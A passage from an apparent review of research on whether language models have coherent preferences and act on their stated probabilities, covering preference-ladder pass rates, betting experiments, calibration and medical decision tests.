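| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Model size predicted the pass rate poorly. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped the smallest most.

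The models understood the ladders. When they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the reversals are real contradictions. A model may prefer the fifth rung to the fourth, the fourth to some other statement, and that statement to the fifth. A trader can use this cycle as a money pump.

But the pass rate is a strict measure, because one small dip in any of a curve's six steps makes the whole curve fail. If dips were independent, dips in only about 8% of steps would produce a pass rate of 59.5%. This strictness probably explains much of why only 10.1% of curves passed for GLM-4.5 Base, a model with no post-training. Rising curves fitted its results about as well as they fitted any other model's. The researchers read its preferences from token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip counted.

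The measure is also lenient because it passes flat curves. A model that always gave the same answer along the ladder would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, had notably flat curves. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend, so some of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from choices that no longer respond to the ladder.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that incoherence is greatest where the training text contains real disagreement, as one would expect from the example of the three authors. Averaged over the configurations with reasoning, 43% of curves about religion and 39% about personal freedom passed, compared with 89% about life and species. This is weak support, because the figures rest on one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

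The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compared very different outcomes, where a model's choices are less likely to change. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder differ only slightly, so a small change in how the model interprets a question can reverse its choice. Even by the newer measure, preferences have plenty of structure, since the rungs predicted held-out choices much better than shuffled rungs did. A large model's choices seem to follow a rough ranking that is reliable for outcomes far apart on it but not for those close together. The claim that scale alone makes preferences coherent has less support, because coherence did not rise with size within the GPT-5.4 family.

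*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, on questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify a change of answer. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow tasks, to study a particular fault, often took incompatible positions, for example on AI safety. Further training on examples can therefore make a model less consistent.

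### Do choices follow stated probabilities?

When a user supplies the goal, a model's choice can be right or wrong given its own probabilities. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and not answering scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A model with coherent probabilities can still make bad bets if it doesn't base them on those probabilities.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reported large gaps of this kind in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events in Metaculus questions. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's probability and $100 to bet.

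They first checked that the models could do the task, using a fair coin that the market gave a 25% chance of landing heads. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bet all $100 on heads. Someone with logarithmic utility should bet

(0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3

of the money. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got both answers exactly right.

On real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. A model usually chose the same side whichever utility function the prompt specified, so the bets were not random.

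Bets could be small because the market price is evidence about the event. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and sees a price of 40% might reasonably move to 50%. But moving only part of the way towards the price never changes which side to bet on. Since 50% is above 40%, the forecaster should still bet that the event will happen.

A more likely explanation for some of the reversals is that the models confused a probable outcome with an underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event, even though it will probably happen. The coin test couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more probable.

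Two other experiments found a weaker link between confidence and behaviour than one would hope. In the first, models answering trivia questions had a search tool and were told to use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more when their stated confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and method there was almost no relationship. In the second, a user challenged the models' answers. Models were somewhat more likely to defend an answer if they had been confident in it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than small open models.

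Better-calibrated models didn't reliably act more consistently. Across the experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, though this is a rough figure because there were so few models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and action in a task with penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. A simple program that used their stated confidence and withheld answers below the right threshold would have scored much better.

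Those tasks assume that a model has adopted the goal in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid that assumption. They described patients to a model and asked, in separate contexts, for the probability of a disease and for a decision: diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two things should hold whatever the model's goals are:

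- Once the probability is known, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill.
- As the probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group, and more people in that group turn out to be ill. The model must have diagnosed patients using information that its stated probabilities left out.

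The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Rounding could account for some of this, since a model that writes "30%" for both 27% and 33% leaves out information it may still use when deciding. The models did better on the second condition, with only one clear violation, by Llama on fever.

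Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities for the same patients obeyed the law of total probability. They were usually much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Making a model's probabilities more coherent therefore doesn't guarantee that its decisions will follow them better, or the reverse.

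The most recent evidence is more favourable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict everything a model says and does about that case. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three asking for a probability in some form and 13 asking for a decision.

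For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and the reverse was also true. Given two cases with different results, the prediction ranked them correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. For the best models, the probability the model wrote when asked directly gave over 90% of the predictive performance on its own.

The decision prompts also worded the same choice in different ways. A 20% threshold for acting could be stated directly, as a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that won 4 points or lost 1. Weaker models often acted only at higher probabilities when the prompt described a bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions came closest to the instructed thresholds.

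This is good evidence that strong models now act on something like their stated probabilities, and it suggests that the reversals Pal and colleagues found may be partly a fault of older models. It doesn't show that those probabilities are coherent. Each case involved a single event, so the test never compared an event with its negation or with a broader event that includes it. A model that added ten percentage points to every probability could still rank all the cases correctly and act predictably, even though a bettor could make a sure profit from it.

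Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the belief is a property of the model or of a single session. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but they usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.
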